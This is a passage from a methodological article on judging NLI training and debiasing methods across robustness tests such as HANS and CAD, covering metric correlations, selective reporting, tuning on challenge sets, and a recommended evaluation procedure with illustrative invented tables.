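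Methods can differ widely in their accuracy on the two halves of HANS, the entailed and the non-entailed items. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) compiled a table in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that includes two methods with nearly the same total. Product of experts scored 67% overall, averaging 96% on the entailed items and 37% on the non-entailed ones. Learned-mixin, a variant in which the model learns when to use the biased model's prediction, scored 69% overall, averaging 78% on the entailed items and 61% on the non-entailed ones. Learned-mixin therefore rejected more of the invalid inferences, but also more of the valid ones.

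Gains on the hard subset involve a similar exchange. Because the hard items are about 46% of the matched MNLI test set, the change on the easy items follows from the change in the total. Product of experts aimed at hypothesis cues gained 3.0 points on the hard items, but its score on the whole test set fell by 1.8. The easy items must therefore have lost about

(1.8 + 0.46 × 3.0) / 0.54 = 5.9 points.

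By the same calculation, learned-mixin lost more than 11 points on the easy items and gained 2.4 on the hard ones, while confidence regularization lost about 2 and gained 1.5. These estimates are rough because the test scores come from one run of each method. Part of the loss is expected, because a model that stops using a cue also loses the correct answers the cue gave it. The hard-subset score alone does not show the loss on the easy items.

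### Training on sentences like those in HANS

If models fail on HANS because MNLI contains too few examples of the relevant grammar, adding such examples should help. Tu and colleagues tested the reverse by removing non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those whose premise and hypothesis overlapped most. After they removed 6.4%, most models' accuracy on HANS fell to near chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect.

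Min and colleagues created new training examples by swapping the subject and object of sentences from MNLI. For instance, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair neutral. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to the training data and fine-tuned BERT 15 times on each version. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

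| HANS items | Without added pairs (%) | With 1,215 added pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-entailed: subject and object swapped | 19 | 100 |
| Non-entailed: prepositional phrase | 41 | 89 |
| Non-entailed: relative clause | 33 | 83 |
| Non-entailed: conjunction | 45 | 81 |
| Non-entailed: passive | 1 | 13 |
| Non-entailed: subsequence, all | 5 | 23 |
| Non-entailed: constituent, all | 13 | 18 |
| Entailed: lexical overlap, all | 96 | 77 |
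| Entailed: subsequence, all | 99 | 85 |
| Entailed: constituent, all | 99 | 97 |

The gain was not limited to swapped sentences. Accuracy also rose by about 50 points on items with relative clauses and prepositional phrases, although the added data did not deliberately vary these structures. The added sentences came from MNLI and did not use HANS's small vocabulary or fixed templates, so BERT cannot simply have learned what HANS items look like. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represents much of the necessary grammar and needs only a few examples to start using it for inference.

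But accuracy barely improved on passive items or those testing the constituent heuristic, and most of the improvement on subsequence items came from one type, with pairs such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary". BERT also rejected more valid inferences, so accuracy on the lexical overlap items rose from 28% to 73% for the non-entailed ones but only from 62% to 75% averaged over both labels. The total HANS score rose only from 57% to 62%.

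Methods with similar totals on HANS can differ in which of its three parts they improve. The table gives the gains in points, averaged over entailed and non-entailed items.

| Method | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence regularization (Utama and colleagues) | 0.9 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| Multi-task learning (Tu and colleagues) | 13.7 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Swapped sentences (Min and colleagues) | 13 | 2 | 1.5 |

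To explain their result, Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailed MNLI examples with complete overlap (more than the 261 of McCoy and colleagues, presumably because they matched words differently), and 85% of these are of the lexical overlap type. Multi-task learning seems to help a model learn from such exceptions in its training data, so it helps most where they are most common. This explanation does not cover confidence regularization, which has almost the opposite profile, but the results of both methods show that the parts of HANS do not improve together.

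Training on HANS itself is a weaker test of robustness. Every pretrained model that Tu and colleagues trained on HANS items quickly reached 100% on the rest of the set. With the same number of examples from PAWS, the set of scrambled paraphrases, models struggled to reach about 90%. PAWS sentences are longer and more varied than those in HANS, which all come from a few templates. According to Min and colleagues, the original HANS study found that training on HANS items also helped on a different test of word overlap, but only for sentences about as long as those in HANS, which suggests that the models learned a format.

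Robustness to word overlap did not carry over between tasks either. Tu and colleagues trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions, with MNLI, SNLI and HANS as additional training data, and tested it on PAWS. The additional data raised accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Leaving out HANS lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, which is within the noise, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. HANS was the only one of the three designed to counter word overlap, yet it contributed the least. The gain depended instead on exceptions in the duplicate-question data. Without 228 pairs of questions that had the same words but different meanings, accuracy fell to 38.2%.

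### Training on CAD

If CAD reduces reliance on spurious correlations in general, training on it should improve scores on many tests. Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on 8,300 CAD examples (including the originals), on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on just the 1,700 originals that crowd workers had edited to make CAD. On MNLI, the median model trained on CAD did no better than the one trained on the same amount of ordinary data, although it did better than the one trained on the originals alone. On the negation stress test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, CAD gave worse results than either alternative. Minimal edits also add little variety. The CAD set contains 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the SNLI sample.

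Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why. Suppose the premise mentions a lady's two children eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". If a worker changes "eating" to "drinking", the label becomes contradiction. The word "two" now appears in one entailment and one contradiction, so it doesn't correlate with the label and a simple linear model will give it no weight. But "two" also matters to the label, because another worker could have changed the label by replacing it with "three". A valid feature that nobody edits therefore looks as uninformative as a spurious one. For a linear model, Joshi and He prove that if the edits cover too little of the valid information, training on them gives worse results than training without them.

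They then sorted CAD edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, each time on 700 original SNLI examples and their 700 edited versions. The table gives percent accuracy on four types of edits, averaged over five seeds.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Replaced phrases | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples | 74.9 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 69.3 |
| Inserted words | 79.3 | 67.8 | 70.5 | 55.0 |
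| Replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 | 66.8 |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it by 7.3 on replaced words and by 14.3 on negation. Training on replaced words similarly raised accuracy on replaced words and lowered it on insertions. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category, transferred better but did not improve accuracy on replaced phrases themselves. The sentences have the same source and general format throughout, so an unfamiliar format cannot explain the losses. A CAD score is therefore an average over types of edit that a model can learn separately, and two models with the same score may have very different strengths.

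CAD also contains the shortcuts that other tests penalise. Joshi and He found that pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise were entailments even more often in CAD than in the original examples, and that hypotheses with a negation were contradictions even more often. Accuracy on MNLI pairs for which the negation shortcut gives the wrong answer was 55.7% after training on CAD and 63.3% after training on the same amount of SNLI. Models scored below 10% on the non-entailed half of HANS after either kind of training. That doesn't prove that CAD has no effect on reliance on overlap, because almost every model trained on so little data scores near the bottom of the scale. But training on data with these patterns doesn't discourage use of the overlap shortcut.

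CAD training helps on similarly edited test items, at least when classifying the sentiment of film reviews. In *Effects of Human Adversarial and Affable Samples on BERT Generalization*, Elangovan, He and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on a fixed number of reviews and varied how many positive ones had a crowd-edited negative partner. They tested it on the expert-made contrast set by Gardner and colleagues and on other kinds of text. The table gives the percentage correct when no positive reviews had partners and when nine in ten did.

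| Test | 500 reviews, no partners | 500 reviews, nine in ten | 2,000 reviews, no partners | 2,000 reviews, nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | 79.9 | 91.3 | 86.5 | 92.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 84.0 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 86.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 85.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| Tweets | 70.2 | 67.9 | 73.0 | 70.4 |

Training on crowd edits thus transferred well to expert edits but not to other text. The transfer to expert edits suggests that CAD and contrast sets for the same reviews measure much the same thing. With 500 reviews, accuracy on all three other tests was highest when only one positive review in ten had a partner. Someone who chose the training data by accuracy on the contrast set would have used a much larger share of reviews with partners.

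*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports a similar pattern for sentiment. Training on automatically generated counterfactuals gave better results than CAD on most tests from outside the training domain, but CAD did better on counterfactuals that people had written. The study suggests that this may simply be because the human-written training and test items resemble each other.

### Separate shortcuts or the format of one test

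Selective gains like these have two main explanations. A model may have learned several independent shortcuts, so that training can remove one and leave the rest. Or training may teach the model to handle a particular kind of test item, such as a short template sentence or a minimally edited pair, with little effect on the shortcuts it uses on other items.

The debiasing results support the separate-shortcuts explanation. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues only trained further on examples already in MNLI, so their model could not have learned the format of HANS. It still improved on HANS but not on the hard subset, while training on a different selection from the same data improved performance on the hard subset. Min and colleagues' swapped sentences also improved performance on HANS items that differ greatly from them in style. However, the shortcuts would have to be quite narrow, since even within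 HANS the gains did not extend to the passive. A shift in the threshold for "entailment" could also explain part of the gain on HANS in both studies.

Format is the better explanation when the training items closely resemble the test items. It fits the rapid rise to 100% after training on HANS, the dependence on sentence length, and the large gains on edited film reviews without matching gains on other reviews. It does not fit the losses Joshi and He found when models trained on one type of edit were tested on another. These training experiments all used BERT and models of its generation, so whether selective gains persist in much larger language models remains an open question.

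An experiment that varies shortcut and format independently could separate the explanations, because they predict different patterns of results. Researchers could train a model on, say, hand-edited examples that counter the overlap shortcut, then compare it with its baseline on new items from the four tests in the earlier multitrait-multimethod matrix example.

| Test | Separate shortcuts | Format of the training items | One general robustness |
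|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, hand-edited | Gain | Gain | Gain |
| Overlap, template-built | Gain | No gain | Gain |
| Hypothesis cues, hand-edited | No gain | Gain | Gain |
| Hypothesis cues, template-built | No gain | No gain | Gain |

Repeating this with each of the other three kinds of training data would show whether the pattern is general. A control group should train on hand-edited examples in which overlap still predicts the label, because any gain in that group must come from familiarity with the format. The researchers should also report accuracy for each label and how well the model separates the labels across thresholds, so that a model that simply answers "entailment" less often isn't mistaken for a robust one. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points, as for BERT on HANS, comparing ten runs with the training to ten without it would estimate the difference with a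 standard error of about 0.7 points. That is precise enough to detect gains the size of most of those on HANS in these studies.

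## Judging a training method when robustness metrics disagree

Training against one shortcut often raises the score on one robustness test and leaves another unchanged. Someone deciding whether to adopt a training method usually has results from only two or three tests and has to guess the rest. Converting the correlation between training effects on different tests into a probability helps with that guess.

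### From a correlation to a probability

Suppose that a method's effects on two metrics, X and Y, are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation r. Scale both to a standard deviation of 1. Then X = U and Y = rU + √(1 − r²)V, where U and V are independent standard normal variables. If one plots (U, V) as a point on a plane, every direction from the origin is equally likely. X is positive in one half of the plane and Y in another half, turned from the first by an angle of arccos(r). Each half spans an angle of π, so the two overlap in an angle of π − arccos(r), and

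P(Y > 0, given X > 0) = [π − arccos(r)] / π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

| Correlation between effects | Chance that a gain on one metric comes with a gain on the other |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.27 (HANS and CAD) | 59% |
| 0.45 (HANS and the hypothesis-only subset) | 65% |
| 0.71 (CAD and the hypothesis-only subset) | 75% |
| 0.90 | 86% |

A gain on HANS therefore raises the chance of a gain on CAD only from 50% to 59%. The rough interval for that correlation, −0.19 to 0.64, puts the chance between 44% and 72%. The effects on HANS and CAD had the same sign in four of the eight comparisons with real and shuffled explanations.

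A large gain on one metric is stronger evidence of a gain on another than a small gain is. At a correlation of 0.27, a gain of two standard deviations on one metric gives a 71% chance of a gain on the other. In the data reconstructed from the self-rationalization study, two standard deviations on HANS is about 4 points, and a gain of that size would predict a gain of about 0.4 points on CAD.

These figures describe one method in different settings. A choice between methods would require the correlation across methods, which could be higher or lower.

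The formula also assumes that effects average zero. Suppose instead that methods improve each test score by one standard deviation on average, and that the correlation is still 0.27. A method then helps on the second test 84% of the time overall, 86% of the time if it helped on the first, and 73% of the time if it did harm on the first. Nearly all of the agreement comes from the average benefit. So if most published methods improve scores on both tests, that is weak evidence that the tests measure the same property.

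### Reporting the best of several tests

Low correlations between robustness metrics make selective reporting more rewarding. For example, a method might be useless on average, with true effects on five tests that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.27 between any two tests. A typical set of results would be +2.0, +0.8, 0.0, −0.8 and −2.0 points. The mean is zero, but a paper that reports only the best test can claim a gain of 2 points. Such a method will help on at least one of the five tests about 90% of the time.

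With five tests, the expected best effect is 1.16 × (standard deviation) × √(1 − r), where 1.16 is the average of the largest of five independent standard normal values. At a correlation of r = 0.90, the best result would average only 0.7 points. More training runs would not solve the problem, because the gain on the best test is real but doesn't support a claim about robustness in general.

Random error can produce apparent gains where there are none. If a method has no effect on any of five tests and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one result is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Requiring significance at the 1% level on each test lowers this chance to about 5%.

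*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a collection of classification datasets, includes a mock report built from real results. In it, a worthless method appears to beat the baseline on all twenty datasets reported, because those twenty were hand-picked. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compares gradient boosting with logistic regression on 66 datasets. Gradient boosting wins on average, but reporting only selected datasets can make logistic regression look better.

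Selection can happen without bad intentions. Researchers naturally test a debiasing method on the shortcut it targets, and they may never publish methods that fail that test. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that a method's success depends partly on how well it suits the benchmarks its field has accepted as standard.

### Tuning on a challenge set

Researchers can also try several settings of a method and keep the one with the best HANS score. This is tempting because challenge sets often lack a development set. *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) openly chose a setting of its training objective this way, following earlier work. Utama and colleagues, who also lacked development data, left a setting of learned-mixin untuned.

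*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measured score as the goal plus an error. For HANS, the goal might be resistance to the overlap shortcut, and the error would include anything else that raises the score, such as a general shift away from "entailment". If both are normally distributed and each contributes half of the variance between settings, the setting with the highest score is still expected to beat the average on the goal, but by only half as much as its score suggests. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, a higher score among the highest scorers may go with less of the goal.

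Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, describe an extreme case from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. In a dataset called VQA-CP, the answers that are common for a type of question in training are rare in the test set. Almost all methods for this dataset were tuned on the test set. To show what scores well on this test, the researchers guessed at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training. These guesses, made without the images, got 83% of yes/no questions and 49% of number questions right, more than any published method in the comparison. The same trick would not work on HANS, which has equal numbers of both labels, but tuning on HANS can still find the threshold for "entailment" that scores best on it.

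There is evidence that tuning on test data does little harm. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five tasks and chose settings once on validation data and once on test data. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, tuning on the test set raised the average accuracy of eight language models by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Only two neighbouring models with almost equal scores swapped places in the ranking.

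Their result probably does not extend to HANS. Their validation and test data came from the same source, so the same settings often performed best on both, whereas the best settings for HANS may differ greatly from those for MNLI. They also tuned all the models the same way, whereas comparing a method tuned on HANS with a baseline tuned on MNLI favours the method, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge for such comparisons in general. A gain of 1.0 to 1.6 points would be as large as many of the training effects in the self-rationalization study.

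Researchers usually run HANS to estimate how well a method handles a shift that its users did not foresee. Once the method has been tuned on HANS items, the score instead estimates how well it works for someone who already has such items to tune on.

Choosing settings by in-domain validation accuracy avoids this. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) did so wherever earlier work had not established good settings. This approach will often miss the best setting for HANS, since in-domain accuracy and HANS scores hardly correlate across runs, but it prevents tuning from inflating the HANS score. Another option is to tune on some of the HANS templates and report results on the others. Splitting the items at random would not be enough, because both parts would contain sentences from the same templates.

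The baseline should train for as long as the method does, because *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports higher HANS scores in all its settings after more than ten passes through the data.

### The mean, the worst case and separate reports

Once all the results are in, a single summary can still reverse the choice between two methods. These effects, in points, are invented.

| Test | Method A | Method B |
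|---|---|---|
| HANS | +8 | +1 |
| CAD | −2 | +1 |
| Hard subset | 0 | +1 |
| Mean | +2 | +1 |
| Worst case | −2 | +1 |

A has the better mean because its large gain on HANS outweighs its loss on CAD. Whether the gain justifies the loss depends on what the model is for.

An unweighted mean also gives more influence to the test with the more variable effects. In the reconstructed self-rationalization data, the effects on HANS vary much more than those on CAD, so the mean of the two would correlate at 0.95 with the effect on HANS but only at 0.57 with the effect on CAD. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the effects on that test before averaging would make both correlations 0.80.

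The same problem occurs within a single test. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, measured how well an overall score represents the parts of a benchmark. They divided each benchmark into k groups of items that a model treats similarly. If group i contains a share wᵢ of the items and the model's accuracy on it is aᵢ, they give the group a weight

pᵢ proportional to wᵢ × exp[−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²],

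where μ is the overall accuracy and b sets how quickly the weight falls with distance from μ. Their measure, HARMONY, is −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ) / log(k). It equals 1 if all the groups have equal weight and approaches 0 if one group has nearly all of it.

HARMONY varied considerably across 19 benchmarks and 36 models. Removing overly similar items from benchmarks with low values often changed accuracy significantly, as on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions. On BoolQ, accuracy stayed comparatively stable. During the pretraining of two OLMo 2 models, HARMONY first dipped and then rose steadily, while overall accuracy changed only slightly. Average accuracy can therefore stay almost constant while performance becomes more even or less even across a benchmark.

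However, HARMONY would not detect the best-known problem with HANS totals. If a total of 60% combines 100% on the entailed half with 20% on the non-entailed half, both halves are 40 points from the average, so they get equal weights and HARMONY is 1, its maximum. Any two groups of equal size give the same result. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present the measure as a supplement to results for each group, which are indispensable for HANS.

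Judging a method by its worst result across tests prevents a gain on one test from hiding a loss on another, which makes this approach attractive where any serious failure is unacceptable. But noise easily distorts the worst result. If the true effect is +1 point on each of five tests and every measurement has an independent standard error of 1 point, the lowest measured effect averages about −0.2, and this average falls further as more tests are added.

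Reporting results separately avoids both problems, which is why Teney and colleagues recommend multidimensional reports. Readers must then weigh the results themselves, but when two methods have different strengths, the weighing depends on the reader's purpose anyway.

A mean is defensible if the tests measure one property and the effects they measure correlate strongly, because averaging then reduces noise. If two equally good tests of one property correlate at r, the property accounts for 2r/(1 + r) of the variance in their mean. This is 95% at a correlation of 0.90 but only 43% at 0.27. A weighted mean also makes sense if the weights come from a known use, such as the proportion of each kind of input a product receives. The test items must then resemble those inputs, and the template sentences in HANS resemble few real inputs. In either case, the separate results should appear next to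 the mean.

### A procedure for evaluating a training method

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but such checks are clearly rare. The review's advice is for benchmark developers, but much of it also applies to using benchmarks to judge a training method.

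1. Name the shortcut and the expected use before training. "Robustness" does not determine which tests are relevant. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of benchmarks measured something with several components, and they recommend measuring each component separately. It also helps to read the items, because a test's name can mislead. When Diddee and colleagues changed a search of existing benchmarks from programming in Python to programming in Go, the number of available items fell sharply. A good score for "programming" may therefore reveal little about Go.

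2. Choose tests that differ in shortcut and format. Two tests of the target shortcut in different formats show whether a gain depends on the format, which in the comparison by Desai and colleagues predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. A test of another shortcut shows whether the gain is selective, as gains from debiasing often are. Writing down the list in advance, and reporting everything on it, prevents selection.

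3. Train both the method and its baseline with several seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with only the seed changed and found roughly twice as much variation as the sampling error of its 1,000-item benchmark implied. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, then n runs each of the method and the baseline have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8σ√(2/n) at the 5% level. With σ at 1.5 points, as for BERT on HANS, five runs of each can detect 2.7 points and nine can detect 2 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) also arrives at nine runs for a 2-point difference between AI agents with this much variation. Detecting 1 point takes about 35.

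4. Report every effect with its error and by subcase. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models item by item, which cancels out much of the noise. In his example, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 970 independent items. With the same variance, CAD's 1,600 pairs could detect 2.3 points, but the 333-item cue subset only 5.1. For related items, such as the four CAD revisions of one original, Miller uses clustered standard errors, which were three times the ordinary ones on DROP, where many questions share a passage. For HANS, the subcases are the three heuristics, each with its two labels.

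5. Set aside tests at floor or ceiling. If the method and the baseline both score near chance, a zero effect means very little. Near the ceiling, too few errors remain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight safety test suites and calculated their chances of detecting a fall in a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The chances ranged from 15% to 59%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. The report should still list the tests it sets aside, and a test on which only the baseline is at the floor should stay in, since it can reveal a gain.

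6. Check the in-domain accuracy of the same models. One of the simple methods that Teney and colleagues tried on VQA-CP raised test accuracy from 38.8% to 55.4% but lowered in-domain accuracy from 64.7% to 54.2%. The usual practice was to retrain on a more balanced dataset and measure in-domain accuracy there, which gave a drop from only 59.9% to 57.2%. In-domain accuracy can also show that a gain on a robustness test is merely part of a general improvement.

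7. Limit the claim to the models, training data, shortcuts and formats tested.

The following invented results show what such a claim might look like for BERT trained on MNLI.

| Test | Shortcut | Baseline accuracy (%) | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | None | 84.3 | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |
| HANS, non-entailed | Word overlap | 25 | +14 (+9 to +19) |
| HANS, entailed | Word overlap | 97 | −4 (−6 to −2) |
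| Hand-edited overlap test | Word overlap | 70 | +3 (+1 to +5) |
| MNLI hard subset | Hypothesis cues | 76.5 | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) |

The researchers could claim that the method makes BERT accept fewer invalid inferences between sentences with overlapping words, in two formats, but also reject a few more valid ones. They could also claim that any gain against hypothesis cues is probably below 1 point. The total gain of 5 points on HANS would not by itself support any of these details.

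### Costs and shared blind spots

One objection to this procedure is that it takes a lot of resources, mostly because running nine seeds each for the method and the baseline means training 18 models. Running each model on another existing test usually adds little compute, but building a new test takes considerable work. Researchers training very large models may not have the resources for even a second run. They can still report the uncertainty from the choice of items, but they cannot tell whether another run would have reversed the result.

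A more serious objection is that ten tests may all fail in the same way. Suppose that 40% of the variance in a method's effects on a test reflects reliance on the shortcut, 30% reflects the format and 30% is specific to the test. The effect on one such test then has a correlation of √0.40, or 0.63, with the true change in reliance. Averaging over more tests in the same format reduces only the variance specific to each test, so the correlation cannot exceed √(0.40/0.70), or 0.76. Two tests in unrelated formats are enough to reach 0.76, because averaging them halves both the format variance and the test-specific variance. Adding one test in a second format can therefore help more than adding many in the first.

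Varying the format does not help with a shortcut that nobody has thought of. HANS, CAD and the hard subsets all consist of pairs of English sentences, and their creators designed them around weaknesses they already suspected. All are also public, so models may have seen them during pretraining. Boglioni and colleagues tried to check whether OPT and OLMo 2 had seen their test sets, and in most cases could not tell. Writing HANS items from new templates would reduce this risk. For unknown shortcuts, Bean and colleagues recommend studying whether a model's errors follow a feature the test was not meant to measure. This can suggest the next test to build, but no collection of tests can establish that a model is robust to everything.

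### When one test is enough

One good test can be enough to support a narrow claim. If a company wants its model to stop accepting invalid inferences in one kind of document, a large sample of those documents with checked labels is better evidence than HANS and CAD together. One test can also refute a general claim, regardless of results on other tests. A method that reliably lowers accuracy on a sound test of the word-overlap shortcut does not improve robustness to every shortcut.

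One test can also replace another if earlier work on similar methods and models found a high correlation between the methods' effects on the two tests. At a correlation of 0.90, a small gain on one test can still come with a loss on the other, but a gain of two standard deviations almost certainly comes with a gain on the other. No pair of NLI tests in the self-rationalization study had a correlation that high.
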